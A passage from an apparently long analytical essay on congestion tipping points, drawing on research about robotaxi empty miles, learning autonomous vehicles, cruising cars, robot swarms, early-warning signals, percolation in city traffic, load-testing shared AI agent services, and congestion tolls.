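Better data exist for robotaxis, because California requires operators to report their mileage. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analyses the reports of Waymo, the largest operator in the state, from August 2023 to December 2025. Waymo's cars drove 86 million miles and made 13.8 million trips, with a passenger on board for 53.6 percent of the distance. That share rose from 36 percent in the first month as the service grew, but has stayed between 55 and 57 percent since mid-2025.

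The empty distance per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8 miles, and cars now wait about 18 minutes between passengers, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period. The share of total distance driven to pick people up also fell slowly, but the share driven while waiting for a request showed no trend.

A robotaxi that carries passengers for 56 percent of its mileage drives about 1.8 miles for every mile with a passenger. If the passenger would otherwise have driven the same route alone, the trip adds almost 80 percent to the distance driven. If she would have taken an Uber or a Lyft, it adds little, since Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40 percent of their mileage is empty too. If she would have taken a bus, all 1.8 miles are new traffic. The reports do not show how passengers would otherwise have travelled or whether the empty miles were driven during rush hour.

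*Why, Robot* (Smith, 2026) quotes Abdelhalim on why a centrally managed fleet has not done better. Robotaxis start from depots and have to spread out over the city, whereas human drivers start from their homes and are already spread out. A larger fleet has a car closer to each passenger but also more cars driving empty.

### Vehicles that learn their routes together

Autonomous vehicles can slow traffic through their route choices, even when the number of trips stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 commuters with two routes to work. One route is shorter, but its traffic has to give way to traffic on the other.

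The commuters can settle into either of two equilibria. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds if they all take the short route and 65.9 seconds if they all take the long one. When the others all take the long route, a driver who tried the short one alone would presumably have to wait for them to pass.

After 200 simulated days, the researchers replaced ten of the drivers with vehicles that learned their routes by trial and error. These vehicles drove exactly like the people they replaced. Each knew its departure time and how many earlier cars had chosen each route. A single learning vehicle quickly found the best route and hardly affected anyone. With ten, five of the seven learning methods still had not settled after 8,000 days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. Two methods, IPPO and MAPPO, did settle, but only after a long time. The table shows average trips in seconds after training:

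| Starting point and method | Autonomous | Human | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, before the change | – | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Short route, MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| Short route, five unsettled methods | 68–72 | 66–72 | 67–72 |
| Long route, before the change | – | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| Long route, MAPPO | 69.9 | 62.6 | 65.9 |
| Long route, five unsettled methods | 78–84 | 60–61 | 69–71 |

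People lost a lot of time only when traffic had been running well. When they started from the long route, they did slightly better with unsettled vehicles around, while the vehicles lost 8 to 14 seconds compared with MAPPO. The 7-second gap between vehicles and people under MAPPO was probably not caused by learning, because the average for everyone was the same as before. The ten replaced drivers must already have had slower trips.

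Some methods began to fail with only three to five learning vehicles, or about 14 to 23 percent of traffic. They fail because each vehicle tries out routes while the others do the same, so the travel times it learns from keep changing. This differs from the overreaction that makes large populations of learners unstable in heavy traffic.

The result was more worrying when Psarou and colleagues also let human drivers react, by switching to the other route with a probability of 10 percent. Under IPPO and MAPPO, traffic that had started on the short route then ended up on the long one, and the average trip rose from 53 seconds to between 70 and 72, although the number of cars was the same. This resembles a tipping point in the strict sense. The long route is also an equilibrium, so removing the learning vehicles might not bring people back to the short one, though the researchers did not test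 this.

Under central coordination, the average trip rose to 75 seconds in one case and fell to 39.5 seconds in another. The second figure is well below the average in the state that Psarou and colleagues call optimal, so either that state is not the best possible or the figure is wrong.

A network of 22 cars and two routes can't show how a city would behave. An operator could also train its vehicles in a simulator before deploying them, but Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator yet predicts human route choice well enough, so some of the learning would have to take place on real streets. Their experiment is best read as a warning about this on-street learning.

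### Cars that gain from congestion

Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, found a case where congestion benefits the agent, whereas it harms the agent in all the traffic described so far. An autonomous car that has dropped off its owner downtown can drive around until she wants to leave. The aim is to spend as little as possible during the wait, and driving costs less per hour at lower speeds.

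For an electric car, he estimates the hourly cost in dollars as

*c* = 0.2326 + 0.1233*s*,

where *s* is the speed in km/h. The first number is the cost of running the car's electrical systems, and the second covers electricity, tyres and wear. At 14 km/h, the measured afternoon speed on main streets in downtown San Francisco, an hour of cruising costs about $2. At 2 km/h it costs $0.48. Drivers who pay for parking there pay an average of $2.94 an hour, so cruising is cheaper than the average fee at any speed below about 22 km/h.

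A waiting car therefore does best on a street already full of waiting cars. Selfish drivers ordinarily spread out to avoid one another, but waiting cars gather, and each newcomer lowers the others' costs by slowing them down. The slower traffic delays everyone who is trying to get somewhere.

Millard-Ball tested whether cars could do this without communicating. He simulated up to 7,500 cruising cars in downtown San Francisco. At each junction, a car turned into the slowest street available, except for 1 percent of turns, which were random. It avoided streets that were completely stuck so it could still get back to its owner. With 4,000 cars, less than 15 percent of the number parked downtown at the busiest time, the average speed fell below 2 km/h. Cars that made every turn at random were about 5 km/h faster, and cars that did not avoid stuck streets slowed to less than 0.5 km/h. The simulation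 included no other traffic, so the cruising cars caused all of the congestion.

He then took the 86,453 car trips that people make to downtown on a weekday and assigned each to the cheapest option:

| Option | Share of trips | Average cost per hour | Extra km per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park as before, free of charge | 39% | $0.00 | 0 |
| Free street parking elsewhere | 13% | $0.22 | 10.3 |
| Go home | 8% | $0.20 | 5.0 |
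| Cruise | 40% | $0.48 | 2.7 |

The average cost of parking fell from $4.66 a trip to $0.48. Earlier research suggests that the number of car trips is proportional to the parking price raised to the power −0.3, so trips would increase by a factor of (4.66/0.48)^0.3, or about 98 percent. The extra driving per trip adds 8 percent, and Millard-Ball adds the two to get 106 percent more vehicle travel. If the new trips also involve extra driving, the two increases should be compounded, which gives about 113 percent.

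The assumed speed of 2 km/h is consistent with these results. At $0.48 an hour, the average cruising car spends about 80 minutes on the road. If the cars' total cruising time were spread evenly over 12 hours, about 3,800 cars would be cruising at once, close to the 4,000 that the simulation needed.

The feedback could produce a tipping point. If cruising cars travel at 14 km/h and do not seek out slow streets, only 6 percent of trips result in cruising. At 2 km/h, 40 percent do, and the number of cruising cars keeps the streets slow. Millard-Ball did not examine whether a city could remain stable in the first state, or how many cars would push it into the second.

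Several assumptions make the forecast more dramatic than the incentive behind it. It applies a price response estimated from much smaller changes to a 90 percent cut. It also assumes that car parks don't lower their fees to win customers back, that the city doesn't intervene, and that the streets can accommodate twice the traffic. Millard-Ball calls the result an illustration and not a prediction. With other plausible values for the price response and the cost of cruising, the increase ranges from 62 to 152 percent. The estimate of total travel depends little on cruising, because cars that don't cruise mostly drive to free parking farther away. Congestion depends much more on cruising, because a car moving at walking pace or slower covers few kilometres but occupies the street for hours.

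### Private owners and fleet operators

The calculation assumes that each car has an individual owner, who loses almost nothing when the car slows traffic. A company with many cars on the same streets loses more, because its idle cars delay its paying passengers.

Suppose each additional cruising car slows all downtown traffic by 0.01 percent and each occupied robotaxi earns $30 an hour. A company with 100 occupied cars loses $0.30 an hour for every idle car it leaves cruising, but saves $2.46 an hour by not parking it. With 1,000 occupied cars, it loses $3 an hour, so parking is cheaper. The break-even point is 820 occupied cars, below which the company behaves much like a private owner.

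A model of ride-hailing in San Francisco, described by Fakhrmoosavi (2023), supports the same conclusion. Making idle cars park instead of driving around raised revenue by 22 percent, from $29,664 to $36,240 an hour, and attracted 5 percent more passengers. The model used conventional cars. A single driver who parked would get only a tiny part of this gain, but a company that owned every car would get all of it.

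Millard-Ball is less hopeful about fleets. A fleet large enough for the rush hour has many idle cars at midday, and he expects a cost-minimising operator to send them cruising or looking for free parking. Robotaxi passengers also don't have to park, so they avoid the parking charges that now discourage people from driving downtown. Even a large operator bears only part of the delay it causes. If two companies each have half of the robotaxis, each ignores the delay it causes the other and everyone else on the road.

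Waymo's mileage is consistent with either view. Its cars are still a small part of California's traffic, so the company has little reason to consider the delay they cause. Smith mentions reports from San Francisco and other cities of robotaxis circling without passengers, but doesn't say whether the cars were avoiding parking fees, waiting for customers or following a poor map.

### Blocked streets in San Francisco

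Robotaxis can block streets without gaining anything from it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road, some at junctions. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for the company's staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late.

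The cars shared a cautious rule, and one event triggered it in many of them at once; self-interest played no part. Their simultaneous requests overwhelmed the staff, much as a database fails when every client contacts it on the same timer. The waiting cars then took up road space when it was badly needed. A staff large enough to handle a fleet's normally rare and scattered requests may be too small in a blackout.

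### Robots that get in one another's way

Crowding can stop a group even when all its members work for the same owner. In *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2026) asked how many robots to put in a confined space, such as a warehouse. In their simulation, each robot heads for a random point in a square arena and gets a new destination when it arrives. It stops whenever another robot is within a certain distance and within 60 degrees of straight ahead.

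If every robot heads straight for its goal, two that meet head-on stay stuck. The researchers therefore added noise. At each step, the robot picks a random direction around the correct one, with a standard deviation of *σ* radians. Noise frees a blocked robot sooner, but it also makes every path longer, by a factor of about e^(*σ*²/2). Their formulas give the following values for robots that take one step a second:

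| Typical error in direction | Path length | Time stuck when two robots meet |
|---|---|---|
| 14° | 1.03× | about 5 hours |
| 29° | 1.13× | 14 seconds |
| 57° | 1.65× | 2.0 seconds |
| 86° | 3.08× | 1.4 seconds |

Larger groups need more noise. Below a critical level, small jams merge until one big jam holds nearly all the robots, and almost none reach a goal. Above it, large jams dissolve. To estimate the critical level, Liu, Werfel and colleagues compared the average time a robot takes to run into the big jam with the time it takes to get out. At the critical level the two are equal, which happens when

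*P* = 3.2(*r*√*n*/*L*)³.

Here *P* is the probability that a robot's random direction is off by more than 105 degrees, *n* is the number of robots, *r* is how far each can sense, and *L* is the width of the arena. More robots make the right side larger, so *P* has to rise, which requires more noise.

Their main simulations used *L* = 40, *r* = 2 and a speed of 0.5 units a second. If the noise is always set at the critical level, the formulas give these approximate results:

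| Robots | Typical error in direction | Goals per minute, per robot | Goals per minute, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47° | 1.2 | 19 |
| 32 | 59° | 0.9 | 30 |
| 48 | 70° | 0.7 | 34 |
| 64 | 83° | 0.5 | 32 |
| 80 | 99° | 0.3 | 25 |

A robot alone in the arena would reach two goals a minute if it drove straight. Each added robot slows the others, and beyond about 50 robots, adding another lowers the total number of goals reached per minute. The same externality occurs on a crowded road, but an operator who owns all the robots can see the total and stop adding them.

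The decline is gradual only because the noise rises with the size of the group. If the robots keep the noise setting that suits a group of 32, the formula predicts a persistent jam soon after the group grows beyond 32, and output drops to almost nothing. Output can therefore decline gradually past its peak or collapse at a threshold, depending on whether the group's members adapt to the crowd.

The numbers are rough. The theory assumes that robots turn instantly and, outside the big jam, meet only in pairs. It also overestimates how hard it is to leave a jam, and so how much noise a group needs. Less noise would make the paths shorter, so the best group size may be somewhat larger than 50.

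The researchers also tried the method on small wheeled robots in a laboratory in Eindhoven. According to Harvard SEAS's *Too many cooks or too many robots*, these robots moved more slowly and less precisely than the simulated ones but showed the same main patterns. Liu, Werfel and colleagues then compared simple rules with a central planner that knew every robot's position and path. A rule that added noise only when a robot met an obstacle performed well up to moderate densities and needed far less computation than the planner.

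## How to look for a tipping point and what warning to expect

Ordinary overload and a true tipping point can look the same while the load is rising, so a test must also track the resource as the load falls.

### Raising the load and lowering it again

The tester first chooses a load to vary and an outcome to measure. The load should be new demand from outside, such as vehicles entering a district per minute or first requests per second. Flow is unsuitable because any street can carry the same flow in light or heavy traffic, and so would appear to have two states. Accumulation is also unsuitable because the two states in the accumulation model have the same inflow but different accumulations. Repeated requests are part of the jam, so the tester needs to count them separately from new ones. Suitable outcomes include the average wait, the backlog and the share of requests served in time.

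The tester then raises the load in small steps, waits at each step for the outcome to settle, goes past the breakdown and returns by the same steps. The online service that can answer 1,000 requests per second illustrates two possible results. In one case, users never repeat a request. In the other, their programs resend an unanswered request up to twice:

| New requests per second | No repeats, load rising | No repeats, load falling | Two repeats, load rising | Two repeats, load falling |
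|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | works | works | works | works |
| 500 | works | works | works | jammed |
| 900 | works | works | works | jammed |
| 1,100 | jammed | jammed | jammed | jammed |

Both versions break down at 1,000 requests per second, but the one with repeats recovers only below 333.

A tester who measures too soon after lowering demand can mistake an ordinary backlog for hysteresis. Ten minutes at 1,100 requests per second leave 60,000 requests waiting. When demand drops to 900, the service without repeats needs another ten minutes to clear them, and until then it looks jammed. Checking whether the backlog is growing or shrinking is therefore safer. After ordinary overload, the backlog shrinks whenever new demand is below capacity. With two repeats, it grows by 1,700 requests per second at the same demand of 900. A backlog that keeps growing while new demand is below normal capacity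 is the clearest sign of a tipping point, provided no machine has failed for an unrelated reason.

Raising the load too fast also distorts the result, because the system lags behind. In the district that can release at most 200 vehicles a minute, if inflow rises by one vehicle a minute every minute, outflow peaks only when inflow has reached about 250 vehicles a minute. If inflow rises an eighth as fast, outflow peaks when inflow is about 213.

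Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, measured such a delay by blowing air through a metre-long tube containing an electrically heated wire mesh. With slow heating, strong pressure oscillations began abruptly at about 600 watts. When they raised the voltage by 120 millivolts a second, the oscillations began at a power about 470 watts higher. A tester should therefore repeat the whole sweep more slowly. If the gap between the breakdown and recovery loads comes from sweeping too fast, it will keep shrinking as the sweep slows, whereas a gap caused by true hysteresis will settle at a fixed width.

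Since nobody can raise and lower a city's traffic at will, an observer can collect many readings at nearly the same load and count how often each outcome occurs. Two common outcomes with few readings in between suggest two stable states. They may also reflect two kinds of day, such as wet and dry ones, so the observer has to compare readings taken under similar conditions.

Repeating the test at several population sizes shows whether the change sharpens as the population grows. Suppose agents choose independently and the resource can serve 60 percent of them. With 100 agents, the overload rate climbs from 10 to 90 percent as the probability of a request rises from about 54 to 66 percent. With 1,000 agents, the same climb happens between 58 and 62 percent. This example has only an ordinary capacity threshold, so a sharper change doesn't prove there is a tipping point. A change that stays gradual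 in large populations may mean that the agents' choices are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, even 1,000 agents produce a climb that spans request probabilities from about 40 to 77 percent.

If there are two stable states, a larger population usually stays longer in whichever state it is in, because chance fluctuations are smaller relative to the distance between the states. The load at which it breaks down and the load at which it recovers are therefore further apart.

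### Slower recovery as a warning

Operators would prefer a warning they can detect during normal operation, since few would push a live system past breakdown to find out where it fails. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point.

In the accumulation model, this happens because the outflow curve flattens near its peak. In light traffic, a hundred extra vehicles raise the outflow noticeably and soon clear, but near the peak they hardly raise it and take longer to clear.

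Suppose that a deviation from the normal level shrinks to *φ* times its size by the next reading, and that random disturbances with variance *s*² arrive between readings. The correlation between each reading and the next, or lag-1 autocorrelation, is then *φ*. The variance *V* of the readings must satisfy *V* = *φ*²*V* + *s*², so

*V* = *s*²/(1 − *φ*²).

This gives 1.3*s*² at *φ* = 0.5 and 5.3*s*² at *φ* = 0.9. Disturbances of the same size therefore produce larger and longer swings as *φ* approaches 1. For the district, with a reading every five minutes, the model gives these values:

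| Inflow per minute | Minutes for a disturbance to halve | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.75 | 2.3*s*² |
| 150 | 17 | 0.82 | 3.0*s*² |
| 180 | 27 | 0.88 | 4.5*s*² |
| 198 | 87 | 0.96 | 13.0*s*² |

Most of the increase in autocorrelation comes very late. Telling an autocorrelation of 0.82 from one of 0.88 with reasonable confidence takes about two days of readings at each inflow, but a rush hour lasts perhaps two hours. Taking a reading every minute would hardly help, because the estimate depends on how many separate disturbances and recoveries the record contains. Combining many similar days would help more.

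Recovery can also slow near a threshold that isn't a tipping point, so slower recovery doesn't show which kind of threshold is near. Suppose the online service stops for 2 seconds and nobody repeats a request. This service has no tipping point, but it takes 3 seconds to clear the backlog when demand is 600 requests per second, 18 seconds at 900 and 198 seconds at 990, which is near its capacity.

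### Tests of the warning on traffic and drones

Most tests of critical slowing down in traffic use simulations. Chattopadhyay and Gupta (2024), in *Anticipating Tipping Points for Disordered Traffic*, modelled roads like many in India, where vehicles of different sizes overtake without keeping to lanes. They simulated a closed loop divided into 100 sites. Density stayed at 0.01 for two hours and then rose steadily towards 0.1573, where their theory predicts that smooth flow becomes unstable. Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation at five sites in the middle of the road rose gradually before the jam. Two other measures, of how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the fluctuations are, jumped only close to it. The results were similar for regular and chaotic stop-and-go waves.

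Ghadami, Doering and colleagues went further and tested an alarm rule in *Stability and Resilience of Transportation Systems* (2021). They simulated a loop of motorway whose density rose from 10 to 41 cars per kilometre, when stop-and-go waves formed. They calculated three measures from the average speed on 500-metre stretches: variance, lag-1 autocorrelation, and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones. They put these on a common scale and added them. The alarm went off when the sum stayed more than two standard deviations above its running average for five readings in a row. The sum predicted jams with close to 90 percent accuracy, better than any of the three measures alone.

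The researchers also varied the speed limit while keeping density fixed near the threshold. The warning signals rose when they increased the limit and fell when they lowered it. A road authority could use the signals to check whether a measure makes traffic more stable, without predicting exactly when a jam will begin.

The result on a real road was weaker. Ghadami and colleagues used 45 minutes of data from the US-101 freeway in Los Angeles, recorded one morning in 2005. On the last 200 metres of the road, traffic flowed steadily for nearly 13 minutes before the first jam. The combined signal hovered around the alarm level for several minutes beforehand but exceeded it for at most three readings in a row, too few to trigger a warning under the rule from the simulations. Ghadami and colleagues note that the required number of readings may need adjusting for real data, but one jam is too few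 to estimate how many false alarms a looser rule would cause.

*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on real machines, using four-rotor drones whose own controllers can make them unstable. The flight data covered four drones and 91 actual losses of control. The autocorrelation of differences in rotor speed gave up to 0.9 seconds' warning, which is long for such a fast machine. A simple estimate from this autocorrelation gave too many false alarms, so the researchers combined several detectors and compared each with readings from normal flight. A drone can supply hours of such readings, but a growing population of users may never stay at one load long enough to do so.

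### Clusters of congested roads

A city-wide average can hide where jams are and whether they have joined up. Percolation theory, the study of how connections form and break in a network, offers another measure. *Percolation transition in dynamical traffic network with evolving critical bottlenecks* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2015) applied it to city roads. A road counts as functional if its current speed exceeds a chosen share of its usual maximum. The analyst removes all other roads from the map and measures the largest connected group that remains.

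As the analyst raises the cut-off speed, more roads drop out, and eventually the largest cluster breaks apart. *Urban Network Percolation and Traffic Dynamics* (2023) explains that the largest cluster shrinks sharply at the same cut-off at which the second-largest cluster is biggest. This is the usual sign of a percolation transition. The transition shows how fast one can cross the city at a given moment. But the analyst produces it by changing the cut-off, so it does not show that traffic itself changed abruptly.

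In *Multiple metastable network states in urban traffic*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2020) looked for two states in Beijing's traffic by comparing moments when the same share of roads was congested. They used GPS speeds from more than 52,000 road segments. On 27 October 2015, a quarter of the roads were congested at both 7:41 and 7:48 in the morning. The functional roads formed several separate pieces at 7:41, but at 7:48 they formed one cluster that covered almost the whole city. Over 17 working days, the roads had two levels of connection at the same congested share during rush hour, when about 10 to 40 percent of roads were congested. They had only one level from 6:00 to 6:30. Shanghai seemed to have three levels, and Jinan, a smaller city, only one.

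Finding two levels of connection at the same congested share does not quite show that a road network has two states at the same load. The congested share is itself a result of the load, and it does not indicate which roads are congested. *Unveiling Multistability in Urban Traffic Through Percolation Theory and Network Analysis* provides a simple explanation based on which roads are congested in Nanjing, a city divided by the Yangtze. With about 4 percent of roads congested, the study found a large functional cluster when a road linking two parts of the city was working and a much smaller one when it was not. If two equal halves of a city share one bridge, a jam on that bridge halves the largest cluster even if every other road is clear.

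Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the network tends to stay in the same state, as it would under hysteresis. At a single moment, they changed the speed cut-off so that 1 percent more or fewer of the roads counted as congested. The network usually stayed at the same level of connection, which they call "hysteresis-like". But they changed how they classified the roads, not how many cars were on them. The rapid switching on 27 October is also hard to reconcile with a jam that sustains itself, although the network was more likely to stay at one level from one minute to the next than to switch.

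Other percolation studies also find that rush hours are different. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Switch between critical percolation modes in city traffic dynamics*, found that functional roads in the rush hour on working days connect mainly over short distances, while at other times the network behaves as if it also had long-range links. *Detecting the Critical Thresholds of an Urban Traffic System Using Percolation Theory* describes the transition as abrupt in rush hours and continuous otherwise. Taillanter and Barthelemy (2021) reported evidence of a jamming transition in Paris. These results make it plausible that the structure of city traffic really changes, but an abrupt change as congestion rises does not show whether traffic returns by the same path when congestion falls.

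Congested clusters can give a warning only if they change before flow peaks. Ambühl, Menendez and González (2023) tested this in simulations of five cities, in *Understanding congestion propagation by combining percolation theory with the macroscopic fundamental diagram*. The number of clusters rises as separate jams appear and falls as they merge. In the simulations, it peaked at the same time as total flow, and the two had a correlation of 0.93 over the day, so the cluster count identifies the peak but gives no advance notice of it.

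Lowering the density at which a street counts as congested can provide that notice. *Urban Network Percolation and Traffic Dynamics* simulated street grids and varied this cut-off. When it was set to the density at which the whole network carries the most traffic, the percolation transition coincided with peak flow. With a lower cut-off, the transition came earlier because the clusters included streets that were only close to congestion. The number of cars delayed while merging at junctions also peaked before flow did. An operator can therefore choose the lead time by adjusting the cut-off, but an earlier warning will probably bring more false alarms.

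### Predicting how large a jam will become

A warning can still be useful after a jam has begun. In *Spatiotemporal dynamics of traffic bottlenecks yields an early signal of heavy congestions*, Duan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied a month of traffic in Beijing and Shenzhen and traced each jam back to the road where it started. They counted a road as congested when traffic on it fell below half its usual maximum speed, and as part of an existing jam if it became congested within about ten minutes of the road ahead.

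Jams that grew quickly at first generally became the largest. On 16 October 2015 in Beijing, the correlation between early growth and final size was 0.66 after 5 minutes and 0.87 after 15. Part of this correlation is automatic, since a jam's final size can't be less than its size after 15 minutes. Duan and colleagues fitted a prediction rule to one day's jams and applied it to another day. The rule detected about 88 percent of the jams that reached at least 20 road segments, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

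That rate can still mean many false alarms. Beijing had more than 670,000 jams on a typical workday, most of them tiny and brief. The researchers' fitted curve implies that about 3 percent, or 18,000, were still growing after 15 minutes. If the false-positive rate applies to those, there would be about 900 false alarms a day. A fixed list of dangerous places would do no better, because only about 5 percent of large jams' starting points were the same on two different days.

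On average, jams took about twice as long to clear as to grow, which Duan and colleagues suggest could result from critical slowing down. In the hindered-recovery model, by contrast, a jammed road clears slowly because the roads ahead are also jammed. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Scale-free resilience of real traffic jams*, found that recovery time depends systematically on the size of the jam. A long recovery may therefore mean that the jam was large, not that the city was close to a tipping point. To test for critical slowing down, researchers would have to compare disturbances of similar size at different loads.

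### When the warning fails

A system can tip without first becoming slower to recover from disturbances. In the district with an inflow of 150 vehicles a minute, a small disturbance halves in 17 minutes until the stadium empties. The crowd then pushes the district past its tipping point all at once. Ghadami and colleagues distinguish stability, the speed of recovery from a disturbance, from resilience, the largest disturbance that a system can absorb. Their warning signals measure only stability. For the same reason, van Beers and colleagues exclude collisions and sudden faults from their method.

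A fast-rising load leaves less time to act. In Pavithran and Sujith's tube, the time between the warning and the oscillations shrank as they raised the heating faster. Autocorrelation still rose well before the oscillations began, but variance rose only just before. On the Los Angeles freeway, variance was the more robust signal, so an operator who relies on only one of them may choose the wrong one.

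Variance and autocorrelation can even fall before a collapse. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes simulations of an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. As the population's territory shrank, its normal size and the critical size moved closer together, but it recovered faster from small disturbances. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, which would ordinarily suggest growing stability, yet all 5,000 simulated populations collapsed.

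Something similar could happen in a city that removes street space without changing its junctions. Suppose a district then jams at 5,000 vehicles instead of 10,000 but can still release up to 200 a minute. At an inflow of 150 a minute, a small disturbance halves in 9 minutes instead of 17, and lag-1 autocorrelation falls from 0.82 to 0.67. Both changes would suggest a safer district, but the largest surge it can absorb falls from 5,000 vehicles to 2,500. Shortening the queue in front of a server could be misleading in the same way.

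Past records also contain few examples of the states that matter most. Liu, Bai and colleagues estimate in *Hidden high-risk states identification from routine urban traffic* that more than 99 percent of the possible states of a city's traffic never appear in the data. An alarm trained only on ordinary days may miss a breakdown that develops in an unusual way.

### The opposite sign in over-reacting populations

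A population of learners can approach its threshold with falling autocorrelation for a different reason. In the learning model with two roads, a small deviation from the equilibrium split is multiplied each day by 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*), where *a* is the strength of the population's reaction and *b* is the equilibrium share on the first road. This response slope corresponds to *φ*. Instability begins when it reaches −1, not 1, because drivers overcorrect the previous day's imbalance.

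For the two identical roads with a threshold of 2,000 drivers, the slope is 1 − *N*/1,000. If the daily disturbances stay the same size, the warning signals have these values:

| Drivers | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Lag-2 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3*s*² |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.0*s*² |
| 1,500 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3*s*² |
| 1,900 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3*s*² |
| 1,980 | −0.98 | 0.96 | 25*s*² |

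An alarm triggered by rising lag-1 autocorrelation would give no warning before the threshold. Between 500 and 1,000 drivers, even the variance falls. Above 1,000, the growing swings and the negative lag-1 autocorrelation together show that the population is over-reacting. Lag-2 autocorrelation, which compares each day with two days earlier, approaches 1 at both kinds of threshold, so one alarm based on it can cover both.

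The observer needs to record every round because averaging can hide the swings. With 1,900 drivers, the swings from day to day largely cancel in a two-day average. The variance of that average is 0.26*s*², compared with 0.5*s*² for 1,000 drivers, so the larger population would look calmer.

### A measurement plan for AI agents

The same procedure can test a population of AI agents that share a service. The earlier experiments with language-model agents kept their number fixed during each run, so none of them traced a breakdown and a recovery. A test should use a copy of the service, since it has to fail at least once. The operator needs to log five things:

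| What to log | How to use it |
|---|---|
| New attempts, by agent and time | They are the load. |
| Requests served in time | They show how much useful work the service does. |
| Retries | All requests divided by new ones gives the factor by which retries multiply the load. |
| Each agent's choice in every round | The choices reveal how correlated the agents are. |
| Recovery time after a small test disturbance | An increase warns of a threshold. |

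The operator can estimate the correlation between agents from the variance of total demand. If 100 agents each make a request half the time and choose independently, the variance is 25. If the observed variance is about 270, the correlation formula gives a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents. The operator should repeat this estimate at every load, because a shared error message or delay report may make the agents' choices more correlated just as the service fills up.

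The operator then raises the number of agents, or their rate of new tasks, and lowers it again. At several loads below capacity, the operator also pauses the service, very briefly at first and then for longer. In the example with 600 requests per second and two repeats, the service recovers from a 2-second pause but not from a 3-second one. The pause test measures resilience directly, whereas autocorrelation measures only how fast small disturbances fade. Chance may decide the outcome near the limit, so a single run is not enough. Even if the service recovers in all of 20 runs, the probability of a lasting jam could still be as high as 14 percent.

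The results separate three explanations:

| Test | Excess demand | Over-reaction | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load returns to just below the breakdown level | Recovers once the backlog clears | Swings fade | Stays jammed |
| Short pause at a load below capacity | Always recovers | Swings fade if the load is below the stability threshold | Recovers from a short pause but not from a longer one |
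| Lag-1 autocorrelation near the threshold | Rises towards 1 | Falls towards −1 | Usually rises towards 1 |

If the service stays jammed, the operator still has to find the cause. The operator can repeat the test with retries turned off. If the gap between the breakdown and recovery loads disappears, retries were sustaining the jam. The operator can also replace the agents with simple programs that make new requests at random at the same average rate. If those programs jam the service at the same load, the agents' reasoning is not the cause.

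Agents' memories may also sustain a jam, for instance if agents retry more often after a history of failures. This is easier to test with language models than with people, because the operator can delete the models' record of earlier rounds. If the jam clears when agents without a history take over at the same load, the old agents' memories were sustaining it. If it persists, the cause is in the service or in how even new agents respond to it.

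These measurements apply only to the agents the operator tested. In the two-road game, turning on one model's reasoning was enough to jam a road. A model update or settings change can therefore move a threshold even if the number of agents and the capacity stay the same, so the operator would have to repeat the test.

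## Tolls, entry limits and randomisation as ways to stay below the threshold

A driver who joins a road with *x* cars imposes an externality of *x*·*t*′(*x*), the number of cars multiplied by the delay each added car causes per trip. Economists trace to Pigou the remedy of charging her a toll equal to that amount. She can stay as selfish as before, because her travel time plus the toll, *t*(*x*) + *x*·*t*′(*x*), then equals the total travel time her trip adds across the population.

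On Pigou's two roads with 1,000 drivers, a planner wants 500 on the direct road. At that flow, the trip takes 30 minutes and each driver's externality is a total delay of 30 minutes to the others, so the toll should be worth 30 minutes of a driver's time. The trip and toll together are then equivalent to 60 minutes, the same as the ring road, and 500 drivers use each road.

The toll alone leaves no driver better off. Those on the ring road still spend an hour, and the others save half an hour of driving but pay a toll worth half an hour. The whole gain of 250 hours is in the toll revenue. If the authority shared it equally, each of the 1,000 drivers would gain the equivalent of 15 minutes.

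The authority also has to base the toll on the traffic level it wants rather than the current one. Before the toll, with all 1,000 drivers on the direct road, the externality is one hour. A toll of that size would empty the direct road, and total travel time would again be 1,000 hours.

### Why a fixed toll errs

On these two roads, a fixed toll worth 30 minutes happens to produce the best routes at any demand, because the ring road always takes an hour. The toll can still keep people who should travel at home. With 200 drivers, the direct road takes 12 minutes, and one more car adds a total of 12 minutes to the other drivers' trips. Someone who values her trip at 35 minutes should therefore travel, since that exceeds the combined 24 minutes, but she stays home because her drive and the toll together come to 42.

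If the second road also gets crowded, a fixed toll can send drivers down the wrong road too. Suppose one road takes *x* hours with *x* thousand cars and the other takes 1 + *y*² hours with *y* thousand. With 1,000 drivers, the best toll is about 27 minutes on the first road. With 3,000, selfish drivers already split in the best way, and the same toll would add about 83 hours to their total travel time. With 6,000, the best toll is about 48 minutes on the second road.

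Some American motorways have toll lanes whose price changes with demand. Cook and Li (2023), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, point out that even drivers who rarely pay for such a lane benefit from having the option when they are in a hurry. A whole city is harder to price. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, write that an exact charge would have to vary with place, time, weather, accidents and vehicle size. Drivers could hardly follow such prices, and the city would have to track every car. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* adds that privacy objections have often defeated GPS-based schemes. Cities therefore usually charge drivers for crossing a line around the centre, which leaves nearby roads unpriced.

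### New York's congestion charge

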